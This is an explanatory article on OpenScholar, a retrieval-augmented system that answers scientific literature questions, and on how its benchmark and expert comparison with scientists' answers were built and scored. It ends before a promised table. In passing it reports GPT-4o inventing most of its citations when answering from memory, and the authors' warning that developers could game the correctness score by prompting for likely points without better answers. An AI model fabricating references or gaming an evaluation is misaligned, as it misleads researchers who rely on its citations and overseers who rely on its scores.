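# How experts rated OpenScholar's literature answers against answers written by scientists

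## What is OpenScholar, and what was it compared with?

OpenScholar is an open-source AI system that answers questions about the scientific literature. It searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer, usually several paragraphs long, with citations to the papers it found. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit institute in Seattle, led the team that built it. They described it in Nature in February 2026 and reported an experiment in which 16 scientists compared AI answers with scientists' answers to the same questions.

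In that experiment, raters preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human ones 51% of the time when OpenScholar used the team's own small language model (OS-8B), according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). The figure was 70% when it used OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o (OS-GPT4o), and 32% for GPT-4o on its own, with no papers to search. Some of the press reported this as a win for the machine, as in Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). How much we can conclude from these percentages depends first on what each system does.

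### Answering from memory and answering from papers

Literature synthesis means answering a question by finding the relevant papers, reading them and explaining what they show together. One question in the experiment asked how physicists can cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles. A good answer names the main techniques, explains how each one takes energy out of the particle, and cites the experiments that made it work. *An Introduction to Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academics* lists the traditional steps of a literature review, including choosing search terms, querying databases, scanning titles and abstracts, and reading the papers.

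A language model on its own generates text one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before, without consulting any documents. What it retains from training is stored in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. (The "8B" in OS-8B stands for 8 billion of them.) Answering from memory works tolerably for facts that many texts repeat, but badly for references, because a plausible title and authors are easy to generate and nothing in the process checks that the paper exists. In the OpenScholar team's tests, GPT-4o made up 78–90% of its citations. A model answering from memory also has no information about papers published after its training data ended.

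In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's prompt alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from this prompt. Developers can add new papers to the collection without retraining the model, and readers can trace a citation back to its source passage.

Other groups have measured how much retrieval helps. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* tested two OpenAI models on questions from systematic reviews of medical research. Adding the top three abstracts from a PubMed search to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini from 60.3% correct to 79.9%, and the newer GPT-5 from 67.8% to 75.2%. Both models passed 90% when given the abstract of the review each question came from, so much of the remaining error was due to the search. In *Large language models in materials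 science*, a study of questions on making graphene, retrieval raised human raters' scores by 17% for a small open model and by 9% for a larger one from Google. The small model with retrieval scored slightly above the large one without it, which makes OS-8B's results against GPT-4o less surprising.

Akari Asai, OpenScholar's lead author, told the University of Washington that the team first tried a model with Google's search data, but it would cite papers of little relevance, rely on a single paper, or "pull from a blog post randomly". The team therefore built a collection of papers and trained its own search models.

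### The pipeline, step by step

The collection draws on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for academic papers, and the team split its text into 250-word passages. In *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, Asai (2024) reported roughly 250 million passages, which works out to five or six per paper. A full article would yield many more, so for a large share of the papers the collection presumably holds little beyond the abstract. It also leaves out everything behind a paywall, and Asai acknowledged that this can significantly weaken answers in fields where closed-access papers are common. The edition Asai described runs to October 2024, but the preprint's experiments used the previous edition by default, so the newest papers could reach an answer only through searches outside the collection.

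To keep the first search fast, a small model of 110 million parameters (a bi-encoder) converts every passage in advance into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector too, and the system retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest. Semantic Scholar and a web search supply up to ten more papers.

Closeness of vectors is only a rough guide to relevance, because the bi-encoder processes the question and the passage separately. So a second model, a cross-encoder with 340 million parameters, takes the question and one candidate passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This step, called reranking, would be far too slow for 250 million passages but is practical for a shortlist. For questions that need several papers, the ten best passages then go to the language model.

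The language model writes a draft with reference numbers that link statements to passages. It then writes up to three one-sentence criticisms of the draft in plain English. A criticism might be that the draft needs a clearer structure or that it leaves out a topic. If a topic is missing, the model also writes a new search query, and the system fetches more passages. The model then revises the answer for each criticism in turn. All the criticisms refer to the first draft. The team did not have the model write new ones after every revision because this would have slowed the system down and the first set was usually varied enough.

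Finally, the model checks the revised answer for claims that need support and adds a citation from the retrieved passages where one is missing. However, Asai warned that the model can still cite from memory a paper that the search never returned.

To find out what each step contributes, the team switched off one step at a time and scored the answers to 100 computer science questions. The table gives two automatic scores from the preprint, both out of 100. Correctness mostly measures how well an answer covers the points that experts had listed as important. Citation F1 is high only if the sentences that need support have citations and those citations support them.

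| Version | OS-8B: correctness | OS-8B: citation F1 | OS-GPT4o: correctness | OS-GPT4o: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without self-criticism | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |
| Without the extra training | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |

Reranking matters most, especially for citations. Without it, both versions lost more than 16 points of citation F1. Self-criticism clearly helped OS-GPT4o, but OS-8B did about as well without it and scored slightly higher on citations. The team's explanation is that more powerful models make better use of feedback, though with only 100 questions, a gap of a point or two may also be chance. The loop of criticism and revision, which most distinguishes OpenScholar from ordinary RAG, probably explains little of what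 OS-8B achieved.

### How the team trained the small model

The language model in OS-8B began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The team trained it further on the pipeline's own output. They took 10,000 papers published after 2017, had a language model write literature questions based on each abstract, and ran the whole pipeline on those questions. They kept the drafts, criticisms and final answers so that the small model could learn to answer questions, criticise drafts and revise them.

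The team filtered this training data because some of it was poor. The language model that had generated the data also compared first drafts with final versions, and it rated the first draft higher about 20% of the time because revision had over-edited the text or made it repetitive. The team kept the higher-rated version if it also scored at least 4.5 out of 5 both for organisation and for factual precision and citation accuracy. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, errors it could not detect would have passed through the filter.

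The final training set had about 130,000 examples, half scientific and half general. In the table above, training raised correctness by about two points and citation F1 by nearly six. It also helped the model use more passages. The untrained Llama model got worse when the team gave it more than ten, while the trained one handled twenty without getting worse.

### The three systems that faced the scientists

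The expert comparison used 108 questions that scientists had already written answers to, spending nearly an hour on each. Three AI systems answered the same questions.

GPT-4o alone was the May 2024 version of OpenAI's model, answering from memory. The team asked it for the titles of the papers it cited, but it could not look anything up. Times Higher Education called its answers "ChatGPT-written", which could mislead readers who know ChatGPT as a product that searches the web. OS-GPT4o was the same model inside the full OpenScholar pipeline, and OS-8B was that pipeline with the small trained model. According to the preprint, OS-8B took just under a minute and cost about a third of a cent per question, while OS-GPT4o took a minute and a half and cost five cents. Times Higher Education also credited the 70% to ScholarQABench, which it called a "spin-off version" of OpenScholar. ScholarQABench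 is the team's set of benchmark questions, and the 70% belongs to OS-GPT4o.

GPT-4o alone and OS-GPT4o use the same language model, so the difference between 32% and 70% shows what the pipeline as a whole adds. It doesn't show how much each part contributes, because the raters never saw a version in which GPT-4o gets the retrieved passages in its prompt and writes an answer with no criticism or revision. The team did score that version automatically. On the computer science questions, correctness rose from 45.0 for GPT-4o alone to 52.4 with the passages and 57.7 with the full pipeline. If the raters' preferences followed the same pattern, retrieval alone would account for somewhat more than half of the improvement.

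OS-8B and OS-GPT4o use the same collection and the same search models, so the gap between 51% and 70% comes mainly from the language model. The language model writes the criticisms and follow-up search queries as well as the answer, so a stronger one may lead to different papers as well as better sentences. The team had trained the small model specifically for these tasks but used GPT-4o without further training.

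The human evaluation left out some useful comparisons. Raters saw no answers from the small model without the pipeline, so their ratings can't show how much of OS-8B's performance comes from its search. They also saw no answers from two rival systems that do search: Perplexity Pro, a commercial service, and PaperQA2, a literature tool that runs on GPT-4o. The team compared OpenScholar with those two only on automatic scores.

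### From preprint to Nature

Asai announced the system on 19 November 2024, and the team posted the preprint the same month. Nature published the paper on 4 February 2026. The two abstracts give the same win rates but different leads in correctness for OS-8B. The preprint's abstract gave leads of 5% over GPT-4o and 7% over PaperQA2. The Nature abstract, which the librarian Gary Price (2026) reproduced in *Journal Article*, gives 6.1% and 5.5%. The later figures match the results table that was already in the preprint, so the change looks like a correction to the abstract, not a new experiment. They are differences in points on a 100-point scale, not percentages of the other systems' scores.

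According to a Nature news item that Price excerpted, OpenAI and other firms used similar methods during those 14 months to add "deep research" tools to their commercial models, which greatly improved their accuracy. The baseline, GPT-4o alone, therefore represents a language model without search as of mid-2024, and the 32% is weak evidence about later products.

Asai led the project as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and was a research scientist at Ai2 by the time the paper appeared. In July 2025 Asai announced plans to join Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor in autumn 2026. The senior author, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, was an associate professor at the University of Washington and a senior director at Ai2. Their co-authors came from the University of Washington, Ai2, Meta, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University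 of North Carolina.

The same team built the system, assembled the benchmark and ran the expert comparison. This is common in the field, but it means that people with a stake in the outcome chose the questions, rivals and rating scales. However, the team has been unusually open about its work. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) confirms that the trained models, search index and data are free for anyone to use, so outsiders can check much of the work. The team's claim is also more modest than some headlines. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the journal's press release, reports the team's caution that systems of this kind cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

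Times Higher Education reported that by February 2026 more than 30,000 people had tried the public demo and sent it nearly 90,000 questions. Ai2 has since built on the work in Asta, its set of research tools for scientists, and in a line of models that search in several steps before writing a longer report. Ai2 presented the latest of these models in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* on 1 December 2026. It has 4 billion parameters, half as many as OS-8B.

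## Where did the questions and the human answers come from?

The 108 questions in the expert comparison are a small part of ScholarQABench. The preprint *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the system and this benchmark, and it describes seven datasets. The team adapted three from earlier research and had experts write the other four. Questions in the adapted sets can be answered from one paper, while the new questions generally require several.

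| Dataset | Field | Task | Questions | What the team could check answers against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedicine | Judge a claim true or false | 208 | Correct label |
| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | Answer yes or no | 843 | Correct label |
| QASA | Computer science | Explain a point in one paper | 1,375 | Written answer |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | Write a long answer | 100 | List of required points |
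| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | Write a long answer | 1,451 | Nothing |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | Write a long answer | 1,308 | Nothing |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | Write a long answer | 108 | Full answer by a scientist |

The 2,967 "expert-written queries" in the preprint's abstract are the sum of the four new sets and exclude the 2,426 adapted questions. The abstract's "208 long-form answers" combine the 108 written answers in ScholarQA-Multi with the 100 lists of required points in ScholarQA-CS. In their introduction, the team describe all 208 as the work of doctoral students and postdocs who spent about an hour on each, but that description fits only the 108 written answers. The lists are marking schemes, so the team could not have given them to raters as scientists' answers.

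The other 2,759 new questions, 93% of the total, have no reference answer, so the team could check only whether a system's citations supported its text. The comparison with scientists uses fewer than 4% of the new questions, so the size of the benchmark does little to strengthen it.

### Questions that one paper can answer

SciFact consists of biomedical claims written by experts. The original task was to find the evidence for or against each claim in a set of 5,000 abstracts. The OpenScholar team kept only claims that the evidence clearly supports or contradicts and made systems search a far larger collection. One true claim is that the 1,000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map rare genetic variants with stronger effects than common ones.

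Each PubMedQA question comes with a medical paper's abstract that contains the answer, but here too the team withheld the abstract. They also dropped the questions whose correct answer was "maybe". One question is whether it is useful and practical for psychiatrists to have patients regularly rate the severity of their own depression, and the correct answer is yes. QASA's questions call for explanations of details in particular AI papers, such as the side effects of a technique called group convolution in a paper on ShuffleNet, a compact image-recognition network.

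These sets test whether a system can find the right paper and read it correctly. They are useful for checking the search models, but they don't require synthesis, and the raters saw none of these questions.

### Questions that need several papers

For ScholarQA-CS, the team recruited professors, postdocs and research scientists with doctorates in computer science. These experts wrote 100 questions on subjects including networks, algorithms, human-computer interaction and AI. One question was which public datasets researchers use to test Python type inference software, which works out what kind of data each part of a program handles.

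Two other annotators then drew up a list of what a good answer to each question should contain. They first searched the literature for about 40 minutes without using any language models. Next they spent another 20 to 50 minutes reading answers from four AI systems, including GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, and revised their lists. They could also paste text from these answers into the list as supporting quotes. The average list has 4.4 points. (The preprint's section on limitations gives 110 items in this set instead of 100, perhaps because both annotators made lists for ten of the questions.)

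The team had argued against using AI text as a reference, because doing so can favour models from the same family. Reading AI answers may have helped the annotators notice gaps in their lists, but it also means the lists, unlike the 108 written answers, are not purely human work. Ai2 has since developed ScholarQA-CS into ScholarQA-CS2, which is part of its AstaBench collection of tests.

Six experts with doctorates wrote all 2,759 questions in biomedicine and neuroscience. The team asked them to choose a paper in their area and imagine what its authors might have wanted to learn from the literature during their research. They could write up to ten questions per paper, so they used at least 276 papers. One paper, on delivering peptide drugs by mouth, led to a question about the types of GLP-1 analogue (drugs that mimic a gut hormone) for treating diabetes.

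The instructions ruled out questions that a single study could answer, such as how far a cancer drug shrank tumours in one named trial. For each question, the experts also estimated how many papers a person would have to examine to answer it accurately: 1, 10, 100, or at least 1,000. They did not have to find the answer or check that one existed, and the team told them that some realistic questions have no answer in the current literature. Asai and colleagues say they collected no answers to the questions because of the cost of annotation.

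### The 108 questions that scientists answered

The team wanted experts to ask questions they wanted answered, not ones they already knew the answer to or could look up in one paper. The team intended this for all the new sets, but it fits ScholarQA-Multi better than the biomedicine and neuroscience sets, where experts were guessing what other people would ask.

Many of the published examples read like questions from a working scientist. One person has read that GPT-4 is the best model for evaluating text and asks what people do when GPT-4 also wrote the text, since it might favour its own work. Another wants papers on generating synthetic data, especially hard reasoning problems. In biomedicine, someone asks whether microcapsules can cross the blood–brain barrier, and in physics, someone asks for recent experiments confirming the Casimir force (a tiny attraction between surfaces in a vacuum)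 at very small scales.

It is less clear who asked the questions. In the main text, Asai and colleagues write that the experts wrote both the questions and the answers. But according to the instruction sheet in the appendix, writers receive a question and start a stopwatch before reading it. The team also mention assigning writers to questions within their expertise. Perhaps they pooled the experts' questions and then shared them out.

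People who choose their own question have usually thought about it already and may know the key papers. With someone else's question, they may know the wider field, such as photonics, but little about the particular topic. If the writers were answering other people's questions, the human answers show what a trained scientist can find out in about an hour. That is still worth knowing, but it is less than most readers would expect from the word "expert".

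Some of the questions probably came from people close to the project. The preprint credits ten of its authors with collecting ScholarQA-Multi, though it does not specify whether any of them wrote questions or answers. Several of the published computer science questions concern methods the team used to build OpenScholar, including synthetic training data, language models as judges and the training of search models. One example in the appendix comes from someone who plans to generate training data with GPT-4o and filter it with the same model, much as the team did with Llama. These are real research questions, but they suggest that the computer science part of the set leans towards the developers' interests.

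### How the writers worked

Twelve doctoral students and postdocs at U.S. research institutions wrote the answers. All had at least three years of research experience and had published several papers in their fields. The benchmark's most senior contributors, a group of professors and research scientists, wrote the questions for ScholarQA-CS but none of the answers.

The writers could use Google, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, but not ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or other tools that run on language models. This ban kept the human answers independent of the systems under test. In KIWI, an earlier set of 200 questions, the answers had come mainly from language models, and people had checked or edited them. The ban also means the experiment compares AI with scientists working without AI, and doesn't measure what the same scientists would have produced with OpenScholar's help.

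The writers had to cite a source for every sentence that needed support. For each citation, they also had to supply the paper's title, its Semantic Scholar ID, a link and the paragraph that supported their statement. This made the answers easy to check, but the copying and pasting probably left less time for reading and writing.

Scientists took about 56 minutes on average to write each answer. The team reports averages of at least half an hour in every subject and over an hour in some, with physics reaching about 83 minutes. Of the five answers published with individual times, the fastest took 32 minutes and discussed whether alignment training, which shapes how a language model responds to users, also teaches it new knowledge. The slowest took 45 minutes and was about simulating black holes. All five were quicker than the overall average, so the slower physics answers may have raised that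 average considerably.

Asai and colleagues report paying the writers an average of 35–40 dollars "per person", but it is unclear what that covered. Twelve people wrote 108 answers, an average of nine each, which would take about eight and a half hours. If the payment covered all of that work, the writers earned between four and five dollars an hour. The figure is more likely an hourly rate or a fee per answer. The team mention no extra reward for better answers.

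The human answers average 289.5 words and six citations in the preprint. Times Higher Education, reporting on the Nature version, gives an average of 424 words.

The instruction sheet sets no target for length, breadth or number of papers. But the raters scored coverage, and under their guidelines only answers that also raised important points beyond the question could get the top mark. The writers may not have known this. A scientist told to answer a question can reasonably stop once it is answered, whereas OpenScholar's self-criticism step can add missing topics. The writers would have had a fairer chance if the team had given them the rating guidelines in advance.

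### Is a one-hour answer a fair baseline?

Nobody in the experiment wrote a literature review in the usual academic sense, although Times Higher Education reported in a headline that the chatbot outperformed PhDs on "literature reviews". A later headline from the same outlet, *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026), gives a better idea of how long a review normally takes.

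Reviews also draw on many more papers. McGuire (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested AI tools against a published review of a weather pattern known as the Spanish plume. That review drew on 102 articles, but only 18 discussed the Spanish plume in any depth, and the other 84 mentioned it in passing. Someone who read six of those 18 would have covered a third of the main papers, but would have had little chance to notice where studies disagree or whether a frequently repeated claim goes back to a single source. This comparison is rough, because some of the 108 questions are narrower than the subject of a full review. A question about cooling one kind of particle may need only a handful of papers.

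The second part of the objection is that the answers fall short of the best an expert can do, and the published examples support this. One question was which methods can simulate pairs of black holes in numerical relativity, the field that solves Einstein's equations by computer. The writer describes the stages of a merger and lists three families of models for the resulting gravitational waves, but doesn't name any of the techniques for solving the equations on a computer that a specialist would expect.

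Another writer spent 39 minutes answering a question about the benefits of semiconducting polymers for detecting tumours. More than half of the answer is mainly about quantum dots and iron oxide particles, which are different materials, and one sentence has a word missing. A second reader would probably have caught both problems. Published reviews are normally checked by colleagues and revised, but the team describe neither step for these answers.

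Other answers were much stronger. The one on the Casimir force describes three experiments from 2017 to 2021 and explains how each detected the force. The rater gave it full marks for organisation, relevance and coverage. We can't infer from a handful of published examples how many of the 108 were this good, but the examples do show that the human answers varied in quality. A system can therefore win many comparisons against them without matching the best ones.

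The small number of writers is also a limitation. Each wrote nine answers on average, so one hurried or unusually careful writer could affect about a twelfth of the comparison. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set may introduce statistical variance and biases from the expertise of the people involved. The team also collected only one human answer per question. If two scientists had answered each question, raters could have compared the human answers with each other, and we would know how much the result depends on who wrote them.

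### What the authors can say in reply

Scientists do ask questions like these, and they often want a page of orientation with a few good references, not a finished review. An hour is a generous amount of time for a colleague to spend on such a request. Hannaneh Hajishirzi told the University of Washington that the public demo attracted far more queries than the team had expected, so there is demand for quick answers from the literature. That makes the general task look realistic, though it doesn't prove that the 108 questions resemble what users of the demo ask.

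The writers were also qualified for the task. Doctoral students and postdocs do much of the reading in many research groups, and the team required both experience and publications. A more senior scientist might know the classic papers better, but it is far from certain that they would write a better answer in an hour on a topic slightly outside their speciality.

Some of the conditions favoured the writers. The team collected ScholarQA-Multi in September 2024 and asked for questions about the most recent literature. OpenScholar's default collection of papers in the experiments ended in January 2023, whereas the writers had no cut-off.

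The writers may also have benefited from access to paywalled papers. People at research institutions can usually read many that OpenScholar lacks, but the preprint does not record how much the writers relied on this access. McGuire found that it can make a large difference, at least for AI tools. With access to a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 of the 102 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. OpenScholar could therefore have been at a disadvantage on topics with many paywalled papers.

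The researchers' claim is narrower than the headline. In their conclusion, they compare OpenScholar with "expert annotators" and mention that each answer took an hour. Nature Asia's press release kept the word "annotators", while the University of Washington called the writers "subject experts", which leaves out the conditions they worked under. The team's caution about full automation was already in the preprint.

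On balance, the human answers are a reasonable baseline for a limited task, in which a competent early-career scientist answers a question in about an hour, without AI or a second draft. If OpenScholar does as well in a minute, it is useful to anyone who would otherwise spend the hour. But this comparison is little evidence of how the system compares with a specialist who has followed a topic for years, or with a review that several people have spent weeks on.

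### Fields the questions leave out

The benchmark covers the four disciplines listed in the abstract very unevenly. Physics appears only in ScholarQA-Multi, where it shares 108 questions with computer science and biomedicine. Neuroscience has 1,308 questions of its own, but none has a human answer. The expert comparison includes neuroscience only through the biomedical questions, and some of the biomedical writers were neuroscientists.

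Within each discipline, the questions with human answers cover only a few specialities. The computer science questions are about AI and human-computer interaction, the biomedical ones about bioimaging and genetics, and the physics ones about astrophysics, photonics and biophysics. A good result on these questions may not carry over to particle physics or epidemiology, where researchers use different kinds of evidence.

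The benchmark has no questions from the social sciences or other branches of science and engineering. Asai and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to these fields, particularly where access to papers is more restricted. Researchers in AI and astrophysics routinely post their papers online for free, so the expert comparison included fields where OpenScholar's collection is likely to be strong.

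## How does the benchmark score answers without human raters?

Expert raters are slow and expensive, and the team used them for only three AI systems and 108 questions. It scored everything else automatically, using methods that other researchers can run on new systems at little cost. ScholarQABench scores correctness, writing quality and citations separately.

The benchmark measures correctness differently on different question sets. On SciFact and PubMedQA, it is the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o alone scored 65.8 and OS-8B scored 76.4. On SciFact, GPT-4o alone (77.8) was slightly ahead of OS-8B (76.0), and OS-GPT4o scored highest of the three at 81.3.

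For QASA, the team used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the system's answer. OS-8B scored 23.0, GPT-4o alone 21.2 and OS-GPT4o 18.7. Access to the papers probably didn't make GPT-4o worse at explaining them, so its wording may just have moved further from the reference. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that word-overlap measures correspond poorly to human judgements of long answers. They devised a different method for ScholarQA-CS.

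### The correctness formula

For each ScholarQA-CS question, an LLM judge (a version of GPT-4o) gives an answer a score from 0 to 1 on each point in the experts' list, based on how fully the answer covers it. The experts marked a point as a must-have if an answer without it would be misleading or incomplete, and as a nice-to-have if a short answer could leave it out. Must-haves count twice as much as nice-to-haves.

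The points make up 60% of the score. The other 40% is for general qualities that apply to every question: length, expertise, citations, and excerpts from the cited papers. As a formula:

Correctness = 100 × (0.4 × G + 0.6 × R)

R = (2 × sum of must-have scores + sum of nice-to-have scores) ÷ (2 × number of must-haves + number of nice-to-haves)

G is the score for general qualities and R the score for required points, both between 0 and 1.

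The question about datasets for testing Python type inference software has four must-haves and one nice-to-have, so the weights add up to nine. Suppose one system lists and describes all the datasets but adds nothing else, while another gives an incomplete list with plenty of background. The criteria below are real, but the scores are invented.

| Point on the list | Weight | Narrow answer | Broad answer |
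|---|---|---|---|
| Define the goal of type inference | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stress why Python needs automatic type inference | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Discuss the need for a unified way to evaluate systems, with metrics | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| List the public datasets and describe each one | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Explain the different kinds of method (nice-to-have) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **R** | | 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 | 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78 |

If both answers get 0.8 for general qualities, the narrow one scores 100 × (0.32 + 0.13) = 45 and the broad one scores 100 × (0.32 + 0.47) = 79. The question was only which datasets people use, so the narrow answer was the better reply, but naming and describing every dataset is worth about 13 points out of 100.

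The general qualities can matter even more. If the narrow answer had no citations or excerpts and its general score fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the answer would lose 20 points. Asai and colleagues note that systems without citations or excerpts tend to score poorly overall even when they do well on the other criteria.

The team also admits that it set the weights by rule of thumb, and that annotators often asked for background, elaboration or open challenges that the question didn't strictly require. Language models are good at producing background, so these requests favour them over systems that answer directly. The team warns that future developers could exploit this by prompting a system to cover more of the likely points without improving its answers.

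The judge checks whether an answer contains the required points, but no part of the formula measures whether the answer is true. An answer can include every required point and still make several false statements. "Coverage of expected content, with citations" would be a more accurate name for this score than "correctness".

### How much do two experts' lists agree?

Before finalising their lists, the annotators read answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Perplexity Pro and an unpublished prototype that searched for papers and used Claude 3.5 to write its answers. Points on the finished lists have an average of 4.4 supporting quotes each, and the judge uses both the point and its quotes.

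Some of those quotes look like AI text. The dataset point in the Python example has eight quotes, and three of them form a numbered list with "Description" and "Features" labels, much as a chatbot would write. These three have no source links, which the instructions required for quotes from papers but not for text copied from the AI answers. One recommends Google's BigQuery public datasets, which include weather information and Wikipedia's revision history. The marking scheme therefore includes a poor suggestion for someone testing type inference.

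To test how much the scores depend on who wrote the list, the team had two annotators make separate lists for ten questions. The team then scored the four AI systems' answers with each list and compared the two sets of scores. The correlation between them averaged 79.3 for the full score and 59.5 for the required points alone, where 100 is a perfect correlation.

The lower correlation, 59.5, is more informative about the lists, because the general qualities are the same whichever annotator's list the judge uses, and including them automatically raises the correlation. It suggests that two qualified people broadly agree on which answers are better but would often disagree about the order. The estimate is also shaky because each question contributed only four answers, and both annotators had read those answers before finalising their lists.

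### Correctness and cost

The table gives the preprint's correctness scores on the 100 ScholarQA-CS questions and the estimated cost of answering one question.

| System | Correctness | Cost per question (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 46.7 | 0.0001 |
| OS-8B | 51.1 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 0.01 |
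| OS-GPT4o | 57.7 | 0.05 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 0.30–2.30 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | 0.002 |

OS-8B beat GPT-4o alone by 6.1 points and PaperQA2 by 5.5, the leads quoted in the Nature abstract. The team also ran OpenScholar with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, without training it further. This version scored 52.5, barely more than OS-8B, and cost about three times as much.

OS-8B cost less than GPT-4o alone, even though it also reads passages and revises its drafts. PaperQA2 cost at least a hundred times as much as OS-8B, depending on how many papers it processed. These figures are estimates. The team ran the Llama models on its own machines, so it used a hosting company's prices to estimate their cost. For Perplexity Pro, it divided the 20-dollar monthly subscription by the maximum of 9,000 queries a month. Few subscribers ask 300 questions a day, so the real cost per question would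 normally be much higher.

PaperQA2 and Perplexity Pro were at some disadvantage. PaperQA2's developers had not released their collection of papers, so the OpenScholar team gave it open-access papers that OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar had found. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of licensed papers may have limited this version of PaperQA2. Perplexity Pro's interface didn't supply the passages behind its citations, which probably lowered its score for excerpts. Its last place is therefore weak evidence that its answers had the worst content.

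The team was concerned that AI-written reference answers favour models from the same family, and GPT-4o as a judge may likewise favour answers written by GPT-4o. Any such bias would help GPT-4o on its own, OS-GPT4o and PaperQA2, all of which write with GPT-4o. It would put OS-8B at a disadvantage, so it can't explain OS-8B's lead.

### What happened when Ai2 scored the questions again

In 2025, Ai2 released Scholar QA, another system that answers scientific questions from papers. (Its name is confusingly similar to the question set's.) Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on OpenScholar, evaluated it in *Ai2 Scholar QA* using the same 100 questions and the OpenScholar team's scoring program. They scored a range of systems, including OS-GPT4o but not OS-8B, and reported the required points separately, which the preprint had not done.

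The last column below is a calculation from their other two figures, using the 40/60 formula.

| System | Required points | Total | Implied score for general qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 59.7 | 47.5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 48.8 | 47.3 | 45 |
| o1-mini alone | 62.3 | 55.5 | 45 |
| OS-GPT4o | 49.3 | 53.5 | 60 |
| Scholar QA with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0 | 61.9 | 68 |

GPT-4o alone outscored OS-GPT4o by more than ten on the required points. OS-GPT4o had the higher overall score only because it scored about twice as high on the general qualities. The pipeline made GPT-4o's answers better cited and better documented, but they contained less of what the experts had asked for.

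Singh and colleagues mark GPT-4o's score as inflated because the annotators had taken supporting quotes from its answers. That can't fully explain the high score, since o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before replying, scored even higher without any papers, and the annotators had not seen its answers. The small Llama model, also without papers, came within half a point of OS-GPT4o.

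One possible reason is that retrieved passages can distract a model from the question. Singh and colleagues found this with an early version of Scholar QA that could only summarise quotes from the papers it found. When the search results weren't relevant enough, it discussed them anyway and failed to answer the question. A model answering from memory doesn't have this problem, and it can easily supply the definitions and background that many of the lists include.

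OpenScholar's search is still useful, because a scientist who wants to follow up a claim needs the paper it came from, and GPT-4o alone mostly can't provide one. Giving marks for providing the paper is reasonable. But readers who see that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o "in correctness" will probably assume that its answers contained more correct information, and these figures don't support that for OS-GPT4o. Nobody has published the breakdown for OS-8B. Since GPT-4o did so poorly on general qualities, those qualities may well account for much of OS-8B's 6.1-point lead too.

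The totals also changed between the two studies. OS-GPT4o fell from 57.7 to 53.5, while GPT-4o alone rose from 45.0 to 47.5, narrowing the gap from 12.7 points to 6.0. Singh and colleagues attribute OS-GPT4o's change to variation between runs of the LLM judge. When they used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge, OS-GPT4o's score rose to 59.9. Most other scores rose by similar amounts, and the ranking stayed much the same. Comparing totals from different studies is therefore risky, even when the questions are the same.

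In the earlier tests, the team removed one part of the pipeline at a time. OS-GPT4o lost 5.3 points of correctness without reranking, but every other removal lowered correctness by less than three points. If rescoring an unchanged system can move its total by 4.2 points, most of these effects are too small to trust. Scores within one study may vary less than scores from two, because the judge and the program stay the same, but the preprint gives no margin of error. The effect of reranking on citations is more reliable, because it was several times larger and a different model did the scoring.

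By 2025, some models could beat OS-GPT4o on this test without searching. o1-mini scored 55.5 in total and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.9. This is a problem for a test of literature search, even if 40% of the marks are meant to reward good documentation.

### Can a language model replace the raters?

The team used a different judge, Prometheus, for coverage, organisation and relevance. Prometheus is an open language model trained to grade text against written criteria. It scored each answer to the 108 ScholarQA-Multi questions from 1 to 5 on each quality, using the same score descriptions as the human raters. The team also gave it the scientist's answer as a reference, because LLM judges are less reliable without one.

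One version of Prometheus, the judge model, sometimes scored relevance much higher than people did, especially for GPT-4o's answers, so the team used another version for relevance. They dropped usefulness from the scoring because the available judges rated it too generously.

Averaged over the three qualities, OS-GPT4o scored 4.51, OS-8B 4.12 and GPT-4o alone 4.01, an order that seems consistent with the raters' preferences. The untrained Llama 8B with retrieved passages (4.22) and Perplexity Pro (4.15) both scored higher than OS-8B, however. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also scored higher with passages alone (4.24) than with the full pipeline (4.03). If these scores are right, the pipeline's later steps made the writing worse for every model except GPT-4o.

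People had scored some of the same answers, so the team could check the judge, Prometheus, against their scores. The table shows how often Prometheus gave exactly the same score as a rater, and the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

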